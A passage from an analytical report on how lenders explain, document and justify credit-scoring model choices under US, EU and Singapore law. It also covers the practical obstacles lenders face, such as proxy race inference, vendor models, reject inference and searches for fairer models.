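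These rules can also apply to an agency that supplies a lender with credit scores. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA would describe its method only in outline, and it argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the lender would owe applicants an explanation, and it wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

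In February 2025, the court ruled on what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check rated her a poor credit risk. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to weigh the claim.

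This goes further than a US notice, which can give a reason such as "length of residence" without describing the procedure behind the decision. But the court wanted people to be able to contest decisions about themselves, and an applicant who learns the procedure may still not know why the lender chose it or what alternatives it considered.

Article 18 of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers the right to speak to a person if a lender uses automated processing to assess them. They can ask that person for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, give their own view and ask for a review. This would help Dina more than anything in US law. She could say that she was in hospital when she missed her payments, and the lender would have to reconsider her case, though not necessarily the rule behind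 the decision.

Article 18 also affects the cut-off, because it requires lenders to assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt. A lender could ignore D, the harm that a default does to the borrower, in the earlier formula, but that would be hard to defend under this requirement, although the directive gives no figure for D.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also gives people a right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions that rely on a high-risk AI system and significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Anyone subject to such a decision can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, except for fraud detection.

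It isn't clear whether refused borrowers can use Article 86 yet. An online copy of the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, gives 2 August 2026 as the date it takes effect. That summer the EU postponed only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a later chapter, so the right to an explanation seems to exist already. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed part. A lender could reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until those rules apply.

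### What goes in the file

US law requires few records of modelling decisions. For 25 months, lenders must generally keep consumer applications, the information they used and the notices they sent. A regulator can use these files to check Dina's refusal but not to find out who added the extra penalty to her score.

Bank regulators went further. In 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to document a model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand its workings, limits and main assumptions. They also asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who are independent enough to be honest and influential enough to get the model changed. The collections manager who objected to the 11% default estimate provided this kind of challenge. But the guidance was about models that cause losses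 or mislead managers, and it was written for banks rather than all lenders.

The AI Act comes much closer to requiring a record of value-laden decisions. Annex IV lists what a provider (the company that develops a system or has it developed) must include in the technical documentation before releasing the system. The entries below show how a lender that builds its own model might meet some of these requirements.

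| What the provider must document | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| What the system is designed to optimise | It predicts whether a borrower will fall more than 90 days behind within 24 months. |
| Key design choices, with reasons and assumptions | The 90-day target lets the model learn from recent loans. It counts some people who later repay everything as bad customers. |
| The people on whom it is meant to be used | Adults applying for personal loans, including people with short credit histories. |
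| Trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements | The builders dropped a variable that slightly improved accuracy because it widened the gap between two groups. |
| Why the performance measures are appropriate | Wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals both hurt applicants, so the tests cover each separately. |

The Act requires providers to write down their reasons for the trade-offs they make to comply with it. Lenders who follow this duty properly will record reasons that the model cards described earlier almost never contained. But the duty covers only those trade-offs, so a lender could argue that sacrificing some approvals for profit falls outside it. The duty also falls on the provider, so if a bank buys a score from a vendor and sets its own cut-off at 620, the vendor's file will explain the score but probably not why the bank refuses everyone below that cut-off.

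Article 10 also requires providers to consider where their data came from, what they assume the data measure, which gaps matter and whether biases could lead to illegal discrimination. The duty to state what they assume the data measure is especially useful. Under this duty, the designers who used patients' health spending to measure their need for care would have had to write down their assumption that spending reflects need, which might have led somebody to question it.

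The Act places a different duty on the organisation that uses the system, which it calls the deployer. Before a lender first uses a high-risk credit model, Article 27 requires it to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The lender must describe how it will use the model, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the model and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must then report the results to the authorities. This would make the bank think about the people below its cut-off, although nothing in the list requires it to compare 620 with other cut-offs.

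The Act lets the authorities, but not applicants, demand the technical file, so it relies on supervisors for most of the criticism that Loi and colleagues hoped to get from the public.

Lenders don't have to keep any of these records yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *EU AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Shumaker, includes credit scoring among the affected uses. The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

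Many existing models may avoid the duties for longer. The European Union exempts private companies' high-risk systems that are already in use on that date, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that introduces a model in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without an Annex IV file. Monthly retraining can change who gets a loan without changing the documented design, so whether it eventually counts as a significant change is likely to matter a great deal. Some lenders may also argue that a simple scorecard isn't AI under the Act, which covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs.

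### Who may use protected attributes, and for what

US law mostly forbids lenders from using protected attributes in a model, whatever their reasons. According to the commentary in the 2026 rule, a scoring system may use age if it is "demonstrably and statistically sound", but it can't count an elderly applicant's age against them. No other protected attribute can be a variable. The lender also has to check regularly that the system still predicts risk, and must use its own data for this once it has enough.

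A lender that uses age must therefore show that its model works, which is an epistemic justification in Huang and Grote's sense. A lender can't use race or sex, whatever justification it offers. This rules out fairness interventions that set a separate cut-off for each racial group, even if the lender could show that separate cut-offs would make error rates more equal.

As an exception, lenders could set up special purpose credit programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit, and could limit some programmes to, say, Black or female applicants. In 2026 the CFPB banned companies from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. Companies can still use some other traits, such as religion or marital status, but they must explain in a written plan why the programme needs the trait and why one without it wouldn't work. They must also provide evidence that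 each borrower would have been refused credit because of that trait.

Lenders that want to help a disadvantaged group face one of the most demanding duties in US credit law to justify their choice. The same rule that imposes this duty removed the duty to justify neutral policies that happen to hurt such a group.

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive bars lenders from using sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or health to assess someone's creditworthiness. Article 4a of the AI Act, added by the 2026 amendments, lets them use such data to test a model, but only if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be good enough. The lender must restrict access to the data, delete them afterwards and record why it needed them. The EU made this permission available before the Act's main duties apply so that developers can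 prepare.

### How the effects test worked

Until July 2026, Regulation B also covered policies that don't mention a protected attribute but burden one group more than another. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and Regulation B called the test for it the "effects test". The test came from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for jobs that people could do well without one. The requirement excluded far more Black applicants than white ones.

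The test had three steps:

1. A neutral practice has a disproportionately bad effect on a protected group.
2. The lender may keep the practice if it meets a legitimate business need.
3. The lender still loses if another practice could reasonably meet that need as well with a less unequal effect.

In employment cases, the person bringing the claim normally has to prove the first and third steps, and the employer the second. The old commentary gave the example of a minimum income requirement for an overdraft, which might exclude more women than men. A lender could probably keep the requirement by showing that income was related to repayment.

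The lender with three possible cut-offs shows why the third step matters. Suppose group B is an ethnic minority and the lender uses a cut-off of 640, which approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B. The lender says it needs a high cut-off to limit defaults, which is a legitimate need. But a cut-off of 620 would narrow the gap from 20 percentage points to 15 and earn the lender $70,000 more. Even if the lender explained every refusal correctly and recorded who chose 640, it would have no good justification for choosing 640 over 620.

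A lender that uses 620 is in a stronger position. Moving to 600 would narrow the gap to 10 points but reduce profit by an estimated $35,000, or about 1.6%. The regulation gave no figure for how much profit a lender had to give up, so the lender's lawyers would have to argue about what was reasonable and whether 600 met its need "as well."

The effects test therefore in effect required lenders to justify their modelling decisions. A lender needed a purpose, evidence that its choice served that purpose, and an answer to anyone who proposed a better option. The test was stricter in principle where many models were equally accurate, because a claimant was more likely to find one with a smaller gap between groups.

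But the duty applied only when a choice affected protected groups unequally. If seasonal workers were spread evenly across those groups, a lender wouldn't have to explain why it counted Ana as a bad customer. The test started from the lender's business need and gave no separate weight to what a loan was worth to the applicant. A lender also didn't have to disclose its reasons until somebody challenged it.

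### The bureau removes the test

The CFPB's final rule, published on 22 April 2026, deleted the effects test from Regulation B and added a sentence stating that ECOA doesn't provide for one. The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed. The law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, gives the effective date as 21 July 2026. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule, links the change to an April 2025 presidential order telling agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

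The CFPB relies mainly on the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. Employment and housing laws also contain phrases about results, such as "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable", but ECOA does not. The Supreme Court treated the housing phrase as central when it decided in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original test in 1977, had relied only on congressional committee reports, which members of Congress don't vote on.

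Critics reply that the section of the Fair Housing Act about home loans doesn't have such a phrase either, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The bureau answers that this section has an exception for property appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal. ECOA's exceptions, by contrast, all allow lenders to ask about or use protected traits openly.

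Critics also point out that, under ECOA, courts setting punitive damages must consider how far a violation was "intentional", which suggests that some violations are not. The bureau thinks the word could refer to degrees of intention, and counts reckless disregard for the law as one of them. The bureau's reading is possible, but the critics' seems more natural. Neither side's textual argument is decisive.

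The other main disagreement is about race-conscious decisions. The bureau worries that lenders will look at results by race and change their policies to improve those results, which it thinks undermines ECOA and may violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Suppose the lender lowers its cut-off from 620 to 600 for everybody, partly because this narrows the gap between A and B. Defenders of the effects test can say that every applicant faces the same rule, while the bureau can say that the lender chose the rule because of race. More data wouldn't settle whether this was discrimination, because both sides already agree about what the lender did.

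The bureau also argues that the effects test discourages new products and makes AI models more expensive to develop and use. Critics answer that the test is most useful for such models, because it is hard to prove that anyone intended what an automated system does. The bureau accepts that some neutral policies with unequal effects will now be legal under ECOA, and describes this as Congress's choice.

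Two fair-lending organisations and two consultancies sued the bureau over the rule in Washington, D.C., on 27 May, according to the law firm Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They argue that the bureau misread the law, exceeded its authority and failed to follow the required procedure, and they also challenge the appointment of its acting director. The consultancies, which test lending models for bias, have a financial interest in the case because they expect less demand for their services under the rule, as National Mortgage News reported in *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*.

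The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed another suit in federal district court in Boston on 29 October. Their lawyers' press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), cites evidence that lenders refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores and incomes. This is a good reason to care about unequal effects, but the evidence concerns mortgages, for which the Fair Housing Act still allows people to challenge such effects.

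### What US lenders still have to justify

In Ward's terms, the new Regulation B moves the law from the effects of a choice to the motive for it. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, as does using a neutral fact as a proxy if the lender designed or applied it to favour or disadvantage a protected group. Suppose two lenders adopt the same postcode variable, one to keep out an ethnic group and the other to improve predictions, and both refuse the same people. Only the first breaks the law under the new regulation, whereas both could have had to justify the variable under the old one.

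The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in home loans. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' complaint that the two federal laws now treat lenders differently. A bank that uses the same scoring method for mortgages and car loans could have to defend it to a mortgage applicant but not, under federal rules, to a car buyer. Some state laws also recognise disparate impact, so the car buyer's rights may depend on where she lives.

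Lenders never had a general duty under the effects test to test their algorithms for accidental bias, so National Mortgage News goes a little too far in reporting that banks will no longer have a legal duty to do so. Lenders ran these tests because they might lose a case if they didn't, and that risk remains for mortgages. One commenter on the rule expected banks to keep their compliance programmes largely as they were. Others asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to check for racial gaps, but it declined to add this to the regulation.

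The bureau's view of ECOA may also not last. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have held that it does, although the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed that it does without deciding. Since the 2024 case *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. When the rule came out, the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it was unclear whether courts would agree with the bureau. Lenders have some protection in the meantime, because ECOA shields anyone who follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

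### Duties to justify in Europe and Singapore

EU law still has a test similar to the effects test. Directives from 2000 and 2004 ban indirect discrimination by race and sex in the supply of goods and services, including credit. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. To show that a rule is necessary, a lender has to consider alternatives. For example, it could hardly call a cut-off score of 640 necessary if 620 would earn it more money and refuse fewer people in the disadvantaged group. These directives don't cover age or religious discrimination in lending, where protection depends more on national law.

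The directives and the AI Act could reinforce each other. Today, someone who suspects indirect discrimination may not know which alternatives a lender considered. From December 2027, bodies that enforce equality law will be able to obtain a provider's documentation through the authority that supervises the system, if they need it for their work. A court could then compare the reasons in that documentation with those the lender gives in its defence.

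Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, addresses justification most directly. Under its 2018 FEAT principles (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency), financial firms should be able to justify decisions that systematically disadvantage individuals or groups, as well as the use of personal attributes as inputs. A lender that wanted to use sex in a model would therefore need a reason, whereas US law forbids using it. Customers should be able to ask what data about them a firm used and how it affected a decision, and to appeal that decision. But the principles aren't binding, and each firm largely decides what counts as a sufficient reason.

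## Obstacles inside working lenders

Lenders can explain, trace and justify their modelling decisions only if they know the effects of those decisions and are willing to record them. The sixth premise, that working lenders can do this, therefore depends on practical matters such as what lenders may ask applicants, what they buy from other companies and what their lawyers advise. Better laws or more money could remove some of the obstacles, but others would remain even for a lender with an unlimited budget and perfect records.

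Much of the evidence comes from the 35 interviews by Black and colleagues. They didn't speak to anyone at a small lender, and they finished the interviews before the CFPB removed the effects test.

### Guessing who belongs to which group

Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally can't require applicants to state their race. Lenders may invite applicants to volunteer it to help check the lender's own compliance, but most don't have this information. Without it, a lender can't measure the gap between racial groups, so it can't trace the gap to a decision or justify it.

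Many lenders therefore infer race from surnames and addresses. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people with each surname and adjusts them for where the applicant lives. The formula, as Xin, Hooker and Huang give it in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), is

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ (the sum of this product over all races)

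Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. Her neighbourhood is home to one in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and four in 10,000 of its white residents. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for white, so she has a 27% chance of being Black (0.6 ÷ 2.2). The lender can count her as white because that is more likely, or as 0.27 of a Black applicant and 0.73 of a white one.

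The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. This assumption is wrong wherever relatives who share a surname live near each other.

Even a fairly accurate method can distort the gap. Suppose a lender approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, and a fifth of each inferred group really belongs to the other. Then

measured rate for A = 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%

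measured rate for B = 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64%

The lender measures a gap of 12 points when the true gap is 20. If it knew what share of people it had put in the wrong group, it could correct this by dividing 12 by 0.6, which is 1 minus the two error shares of 0.2 each.

But this works only if the misplaced people get loans at the usual rate for their true group. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where they don't. In a rich neighbourhood live 70 people from A and 30 from B, and in a poor one live 30 from A and 70 from B. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points. A test based on addresses assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to A and everyone in the poor one to B, which gives a gap of 100 points. If the misplaced people had been approved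 at the usual rate for their true group, the measured gap would have been 16 points.

Chen and colleagues also tried address-based inference on about 17 million US mortgage applications for which lenders had recorded race. Assigning each applicant to one group generally overstated the racial gaps in approval rates, and splitting each applicant between groups understated them. Splitting gives the right answer if neighbours of different races are equally likely to get a loan, but whether they are is part of what the lender is trying to find out.

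*STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG misclassified 15.1% of Florida voters, and cites research on small-business loans in which such errors distorted measured approval gaps by up to 43%. Researchers have tried to improve the method by adding first names or, in *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023), voter files that show which surnames are common in which areas. Others calculate the range of gaps that fit the available data, as in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019). This avoids the false precision of a single figure, but a wide range may not help a lender decide whether its cut-off is acceptable.

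Asking applicants their race would be better than inferring it, although some would decline to answer. Black and colleagues found that lenders had an incentive not to ask, because regulators accepted inferred race. They add that US law requires lenders who collect demographic data to test for discrimination. A law that made asking normal could remove most of this obstacle for race. For other traits, lenders often have neither the data nor a way to infer it. One engineer said that firms had little interest in testing beyond race and sex because regulators were satisfied with what firms already did.

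### Models that lenders buy

A lender may also know little about the model it uses. FICO's formula is proprietary, as Valdrighi and colleagues note, although the kinds of data it uses, such as payment history and recent credit enquiries, are well known. A bank that buys a score and refuses everyone below 620 can explain why it chose 620, but it may not know why the vendor chose its definition of default or which alternatives it rejected. If people like Ana count as bad customers under that definition, the bank may never find out.

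The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Nearly half of the firms that used AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Outside companies supplied a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The three largest vendors accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named, according to the law firm CMS's *BoE/FCA*. These figures cover every use of AI in UK finance, so they don't show how many credit models lenders buy.

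Some banks may accept less transparency in exchange for better performance. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* describes a 2026 survey of 300 executives in 31 countries. Only 18% said their banks had fully working governance processes for AI models. The survey's sponsors, the software companies SAS and Microsoft, have an interest in selling AI to banks.

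A bank can check how well a secret model's scores predict repayment in each group, which shows some of the model's effects but not the reasons behind its design. McKenzie (2026), in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, advises banks to ask vendors hard questions, since banks are accountable for systems they didn't design. A large bank can make the answers a condition of buying, but a small one that depends on a dominant vendor has less power to insist.

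Black and colleagues point out that US fair lending duties apply to institutions that provide credit but not to companies that sell them scores. Lawmakers could require vendors to show their design choices to supervisors or independent auditors, without revealing trade secrets to competitors. UK firms have asked for closer scrutiny of outside models and data, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

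From December 2027, EU rules will place a provider's duties on any bank that substantially changes a scoring system, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026). A bank that altered a vendor's model to narrow a gap between groups might then have to document a system whose original design it had never seen, so it could decide that leaving the gap is safer.

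### Records as evidence in court

Suppose a mortgage lender with the figures from the earlier example decides not to lower its cut-off from 620 to 600. An honest memo would record that the change would have narrowed the gap by five points and cost $35,000 a year. If a refused applicant later sued, her lawyers could use the memo to show that the lender knew of an option with a smaller gap and rejected it to protect its profit. If the lender had never examined a cut-off of 600, her lawyers would have to get the data and find the alternative themselves.

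For other kinds of loan, a US lender may now worry about the opposite decision, lowering the cut-off. If it writes that it did so to narrow a racial gap, someone could cite the memo as evidence that it chose the rule because of race. In either case, the lender can reduce its risk by not testing or not recording the results. It can still send correct reasons to the people it refuses, but nobody can trace its choice of cut-off or check the justification.

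One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal duty to do so could create new legal risk. Another said that their bank often didn't run statistical tests on ordinary credit models, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change. Interviews like these can't show how many tests lenders decide not to run.

Supervision, by contrast, gave lenders a reason to keep records. Examiners expected to see records of tests and searches for fairer models, and one lawyer said their institution worried more about examinations than about lawsuits. When a model produced a gap between groups, some lenders wrote a memo listing its variables, its performance, the test results, any fairer models they had found and why they hadn't used them. These memos are close to the record needed to justify a model's ethical choices, and are good evidence that lenders can produce one.

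However, many interviewees described such work as a way to defend what the lender was already doing. The reasons given in these memos might not be the ones people acted on. Supervisors also keep the files confidential, which probably makes lenders more candid but prevents applicants from reading the files.

Lawmakers could limit how claimants use a lender's own tests in court, but this would take evidence away from people with real complaints. It may be better to require tests and records from every lender, so that a lender would be in more trouble for lacking a memo than for having an embarrassing one.

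### When to stop looking for a fairer model

A lender looking for a fairer model has to decide when to stop. Equally accurate models can have different gaps between groups, so another attempt might always find one with a smaller gap. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that under disparate impact law, a lender can be liable if a refused applicant produces such a model. Without a stopping point, the lender can't fully justify the model it chose.

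Most of the people who described their searches to Black and colleagues relied on removing one variable at a time and retraining the model. One engineer said this "old school method" no longer worked. In a model with hundreds of variables, others can easily stand in for the missing one. A few lenders trained thousands of models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2% of the best. Some accepted no loss of performance.

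Staff usually debated case by case how much performance they could give up for fairness. One vendor thought lenders were inconsistent because they let a model's performance slip before retraining it, but wouldn't give up as much to narrow a gap between groups. A lender could reply that it tolerates the slippage only because retraining is expensive, but it would still struggle to argue that a far smaller loss makes a fairer model unusable.

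Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a stopping rule. Let c be the cost of training one more model and b the value of narrowing the gap by one point. The lender should stop when

b × (expected narrowing from one more model) ≤ c

It can't know the expected narrowing, but it can calculate an upper limit. After t models, it can be 95% confident that the chance of the next one beating the best so far is at most

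1 − ((t − 1) / 0.05 + 1)^(−1 / (t − 1))

Suppose the best model so far has a gap of 12 points. After 100 models, the chance that the next one has a smaller gap is at most about 7.4%. Even if a better model closed the gap completely, one more attempt would narrow it by at most 0.89 points on average (0.074 × 12). After 1,000 models, the limit on this average improvement is about 0.12 points.

If each model costs $200 and the lender values a point at $1,000, it should stop searching when the limit reaches 0.2 points. That takes more than 550 models if the best gap stays at 12. If the lender values a point at $100, it can stop after 38 models. The rule lets a lender show a court that it searched long enough given b, the value it placed on a point, but choosing b is a value judgment that somebody has to justify.

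The search needn't involve many models. On public credit and housing data, Hays and colleagues found that after about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. In several cases, the gains became tiny before the tenth model.

Choosing the best of many models also makes the chosen model look fairer than it is. Suppose 1,000 models all have a true gap of 12 points, and chance moves each measured gap by about one point, independently of the others. The smallest measured gap would be about 8.8 points. A lender needs fresh data to find out how much of the improvement is real.

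A search that compares models only on accuracy and gaps between groups also ignores how the models reach their predictions. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit models that made identical predictions, although gender influenced only one of them. Such a search would rate the two models as equally good.

The stopping rule applies only to repeated runs of one training procedure. A lender might narrow the gap much further by predicting a different outcome or by collecting data on rent payments. More money would let the lender try more of these ideas, but no formula can show that it has thought of enough of them.

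### Decisions with no single author

A lender may have no single person who knows why its model treats people as it does. Many US lenders separate the staff who build models from those who test them for bias, so that race can't influence the design. The builders often can't see the test results. One engineer told Black and colleagues that testers would tell the builders to change a model, and the builders wouldn't know how. If there was a fairer version, business executives then decided whether to use it.

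In Dina's case, the builder who added the extra 30-point penalty might know that it improved the predictions. A tester might know that it widened a gap, and an executive might have decided that the gap was acceptable. Each has part of the justification, and the lender has deliberately kept the builder from learning what the tester knows.

Some lenders have started to let the team that builds a model test it for bias after the team has chosen the best-performing version. Another lender gives model builders a tool that estimates bias without showing them anyone's race, but limits how often they can use it. The lender's lawyer feared that a builder who ran the tool 150 times could in effect work out the demographic information.

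FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021) argues that colleagues, compliance staff and regulators can review every choice a developer makes, though people without modelling expertise may not understand them well. A lender could make this review easier by paying someone to collect the separate pieces of information about these choices while everyone involved still works there.

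Reasons that people never wrote down are harder to recover, and so are errors in old data. *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* (Szepannek and Lübke, 2021) illustrates the second problem with a set of German credit records that researchers had used for decades. Eleven of the 20 predictor variables needed correcting. Swapped labels made foreign workers appear to be 96.3% of borrowers instead of 3.7%. Another variable combined sex and marital status, so single men could no longer be distinguished from women who weren't single.

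This was a public research file, and a bank may keep better records. But a bank that has merged with others can inherit variables and cut-offs chosen by people it never employed. If the manager who set a cut-off 20 years ago left no notes, nobody can trace her decision, however much the bank spends. The bank can still justify keeping the cut-off, as CarCorp could have done with its cut-off of 500.

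### Repayments that nobody sees

A lender may not know how many of the people it refused would have repaid, even if it knows every applicant's race, understands its model completely and keeps excellent records. Without that knowledge, it can't fully trace the effects of its cut-off or show that the cut-off is justified.

Lending at random gives some idea of what is missing from a lender's data on the loans it chose to approve. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) studied Monedo, which made small loans in Spain and counted customers as bad if they fell at least three months behind. Of the 39,579 loans Monedo approved in the normal way, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of the 1,967 it approved at random.

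Kozodoi and colleagues put the company's usual approval rate at 20 to 40%. If that is right, 73 to 84% of the people it normally refused would have been bad customers, and the rest would have been good ones.

Most lenders have no random sample, so they rely on reject inference. There are several ways to do it:

- Treat every refused applicant as bad.
- Score refused applicants with a model trained on approved ones, and label everyone above a certain risk as bad.
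- Divide refused applicants into score ranges and assume a default rate for each, usually higher than for approved people with similar scores. This is called parcelling. If 10% of approved borrowers in a range defaulted, the builders might assume 15% and label 15 in every 100 refused applicants as bad.
- Give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble refused applicants.

Kozodoi and colleagues added their own method, in which a simple model labels only the refused applicants it is most confident about. The builders add these applicants to the data, retrain the credit model and repeat. The researchers tested all the methods on the random loans.

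| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among the applicants the model ranks safest |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Treat all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label by predicted risk | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweight approved borrowers | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Label only the confident cases | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The last column is an average over approval rates from 20 to 40%. Most of the methods did little better than ignoring refused applicants, and assuming they were all bad did much worse. Kozodoi and colleagues call the potential of reject inference modest.

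The researchers had more success using guesses about refused applicants to test a model than to train it. Tests on approved borrowers alone misjudged the model's AUC by about 0.12. The researchers then added refused applicants to the tests, estimated each one's chance of default, used those estimates to draw good and bad outcomes at random many times, and averaged the results. This cut the error to about 0.01. However, these tests measured overall accuracy, so they don't show that a lender could reliably compare wrongful refusals between groups.

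The corrections work better when the lender has records of exactly how it chose its past borrowers. If staff overrode the scorecard for reasons they didn't write down, the builders can't tell how approved and refused people with the same score differed.

A lender can also pay to find out by approving some people below its cut-off. With the earlier gain of $500 and loss of $4,500, and 11% of people just below the cut-off defaulting, each experimental loan costs $50 on average, which is cheap for what the lender would learn. If 40% default further below the cut-off, each loan there costs $1,500 on average, and even a very rich lender would find it hard to justify getting four in ten borrowers into serious trouble to improve its statistics.

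### Models that change after the record

A record can also go out of date without anyone making a decision. Suppose a lender justifies a cut-off of 620 partly because it results in approval for 75% of group A and 60% of group B. A factory that mainly employs people from B then closes, and B's approval rate falls to 55%. The lender has not changed the cut-off or the model, but the gap in approval rates has grown from 15 percentage points to 20, so the recorded justification relies on an outdated figure.

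*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) describes how software can check a bank's fairness continuously from its stream of lending decisions. But lenders often have too few applicants to detect a change quickly. With 6,000 applicants a year from group A and 4,000 from group B, chance alone can move the measured gap in one month by about 6.5 points in either direction, so the lender might need several months of data to be sure that a five-point change was real.

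Correcting the problem takes time too. Isaca, a professional association quoted by IT Finanzmagazin, says a bank needs months to retrain a model, revise its data and adapt its procedures. More staff could shorten the process. A lender could also require a new record every time it retrains a model.

But it can't speed up the repayments. With the 90-day target, the lender has to wait two years after a model's last approval to see all its results. A lender that retrains every year will have replaced the model at least twice by then.

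## Lenders asked by outsiders to account for their models

Outsiders rarely see how a lender built its model or which alternatives it could have used, but in three US cases they saw a lot. New York's financial regulator examined the bank behind the Apple Card, Massachusetts investigated the student lender Earnest, and the online lending company Upstart let a law firm test its model over about three years.

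### Apple Card customers who couldn't get an explanation

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019, and the bank decided who got a card and on what terms. In November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service couldn't tell him why. One of Apple's co-founders replied that he and his wife had had a similar experience.

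The New York State Department of Financial Services published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Its staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. They found no evidence of illegal discrimination, either deliberate or through a neutral policy with unequal effects. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics got similar results.

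The bank could also explain its decisions, at least to the regulator. For everyone who had complained to the department, the bank identified the facts behind its decision, such as income, debts and missed payments. Husbands and wives who shared their finances typically had different credit scores, and in some couples only one spouse's name was on the mortgage.

The department notes that federal law requires lenders to explain a refusal but not the size of a credit limit, so the bank could follow the law without telling a woman why her limit was so low. The department criticised the bank for leaving customers without an explanation and for making new customers wait six months before they could appeal. It thought the bank had been under pressure to launch the card by a set date and seemed unprepared for applicants to be surprised by their results.

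Within days of the public complaints, the bank reviewed the two wives' files, raised their limits to match their husbands' and dropped the six-month wait. In June 2020 it began inviting some refused applicants to join a programme in which they could get a card by completing steps such as reducing their debts. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had joined and nearly 5,000 had a card. The card's website now describes the data the bank uses. These changes mostly offer recourse, meaning a way to get a better result next time, and do little to show that the bank's criteria are good.

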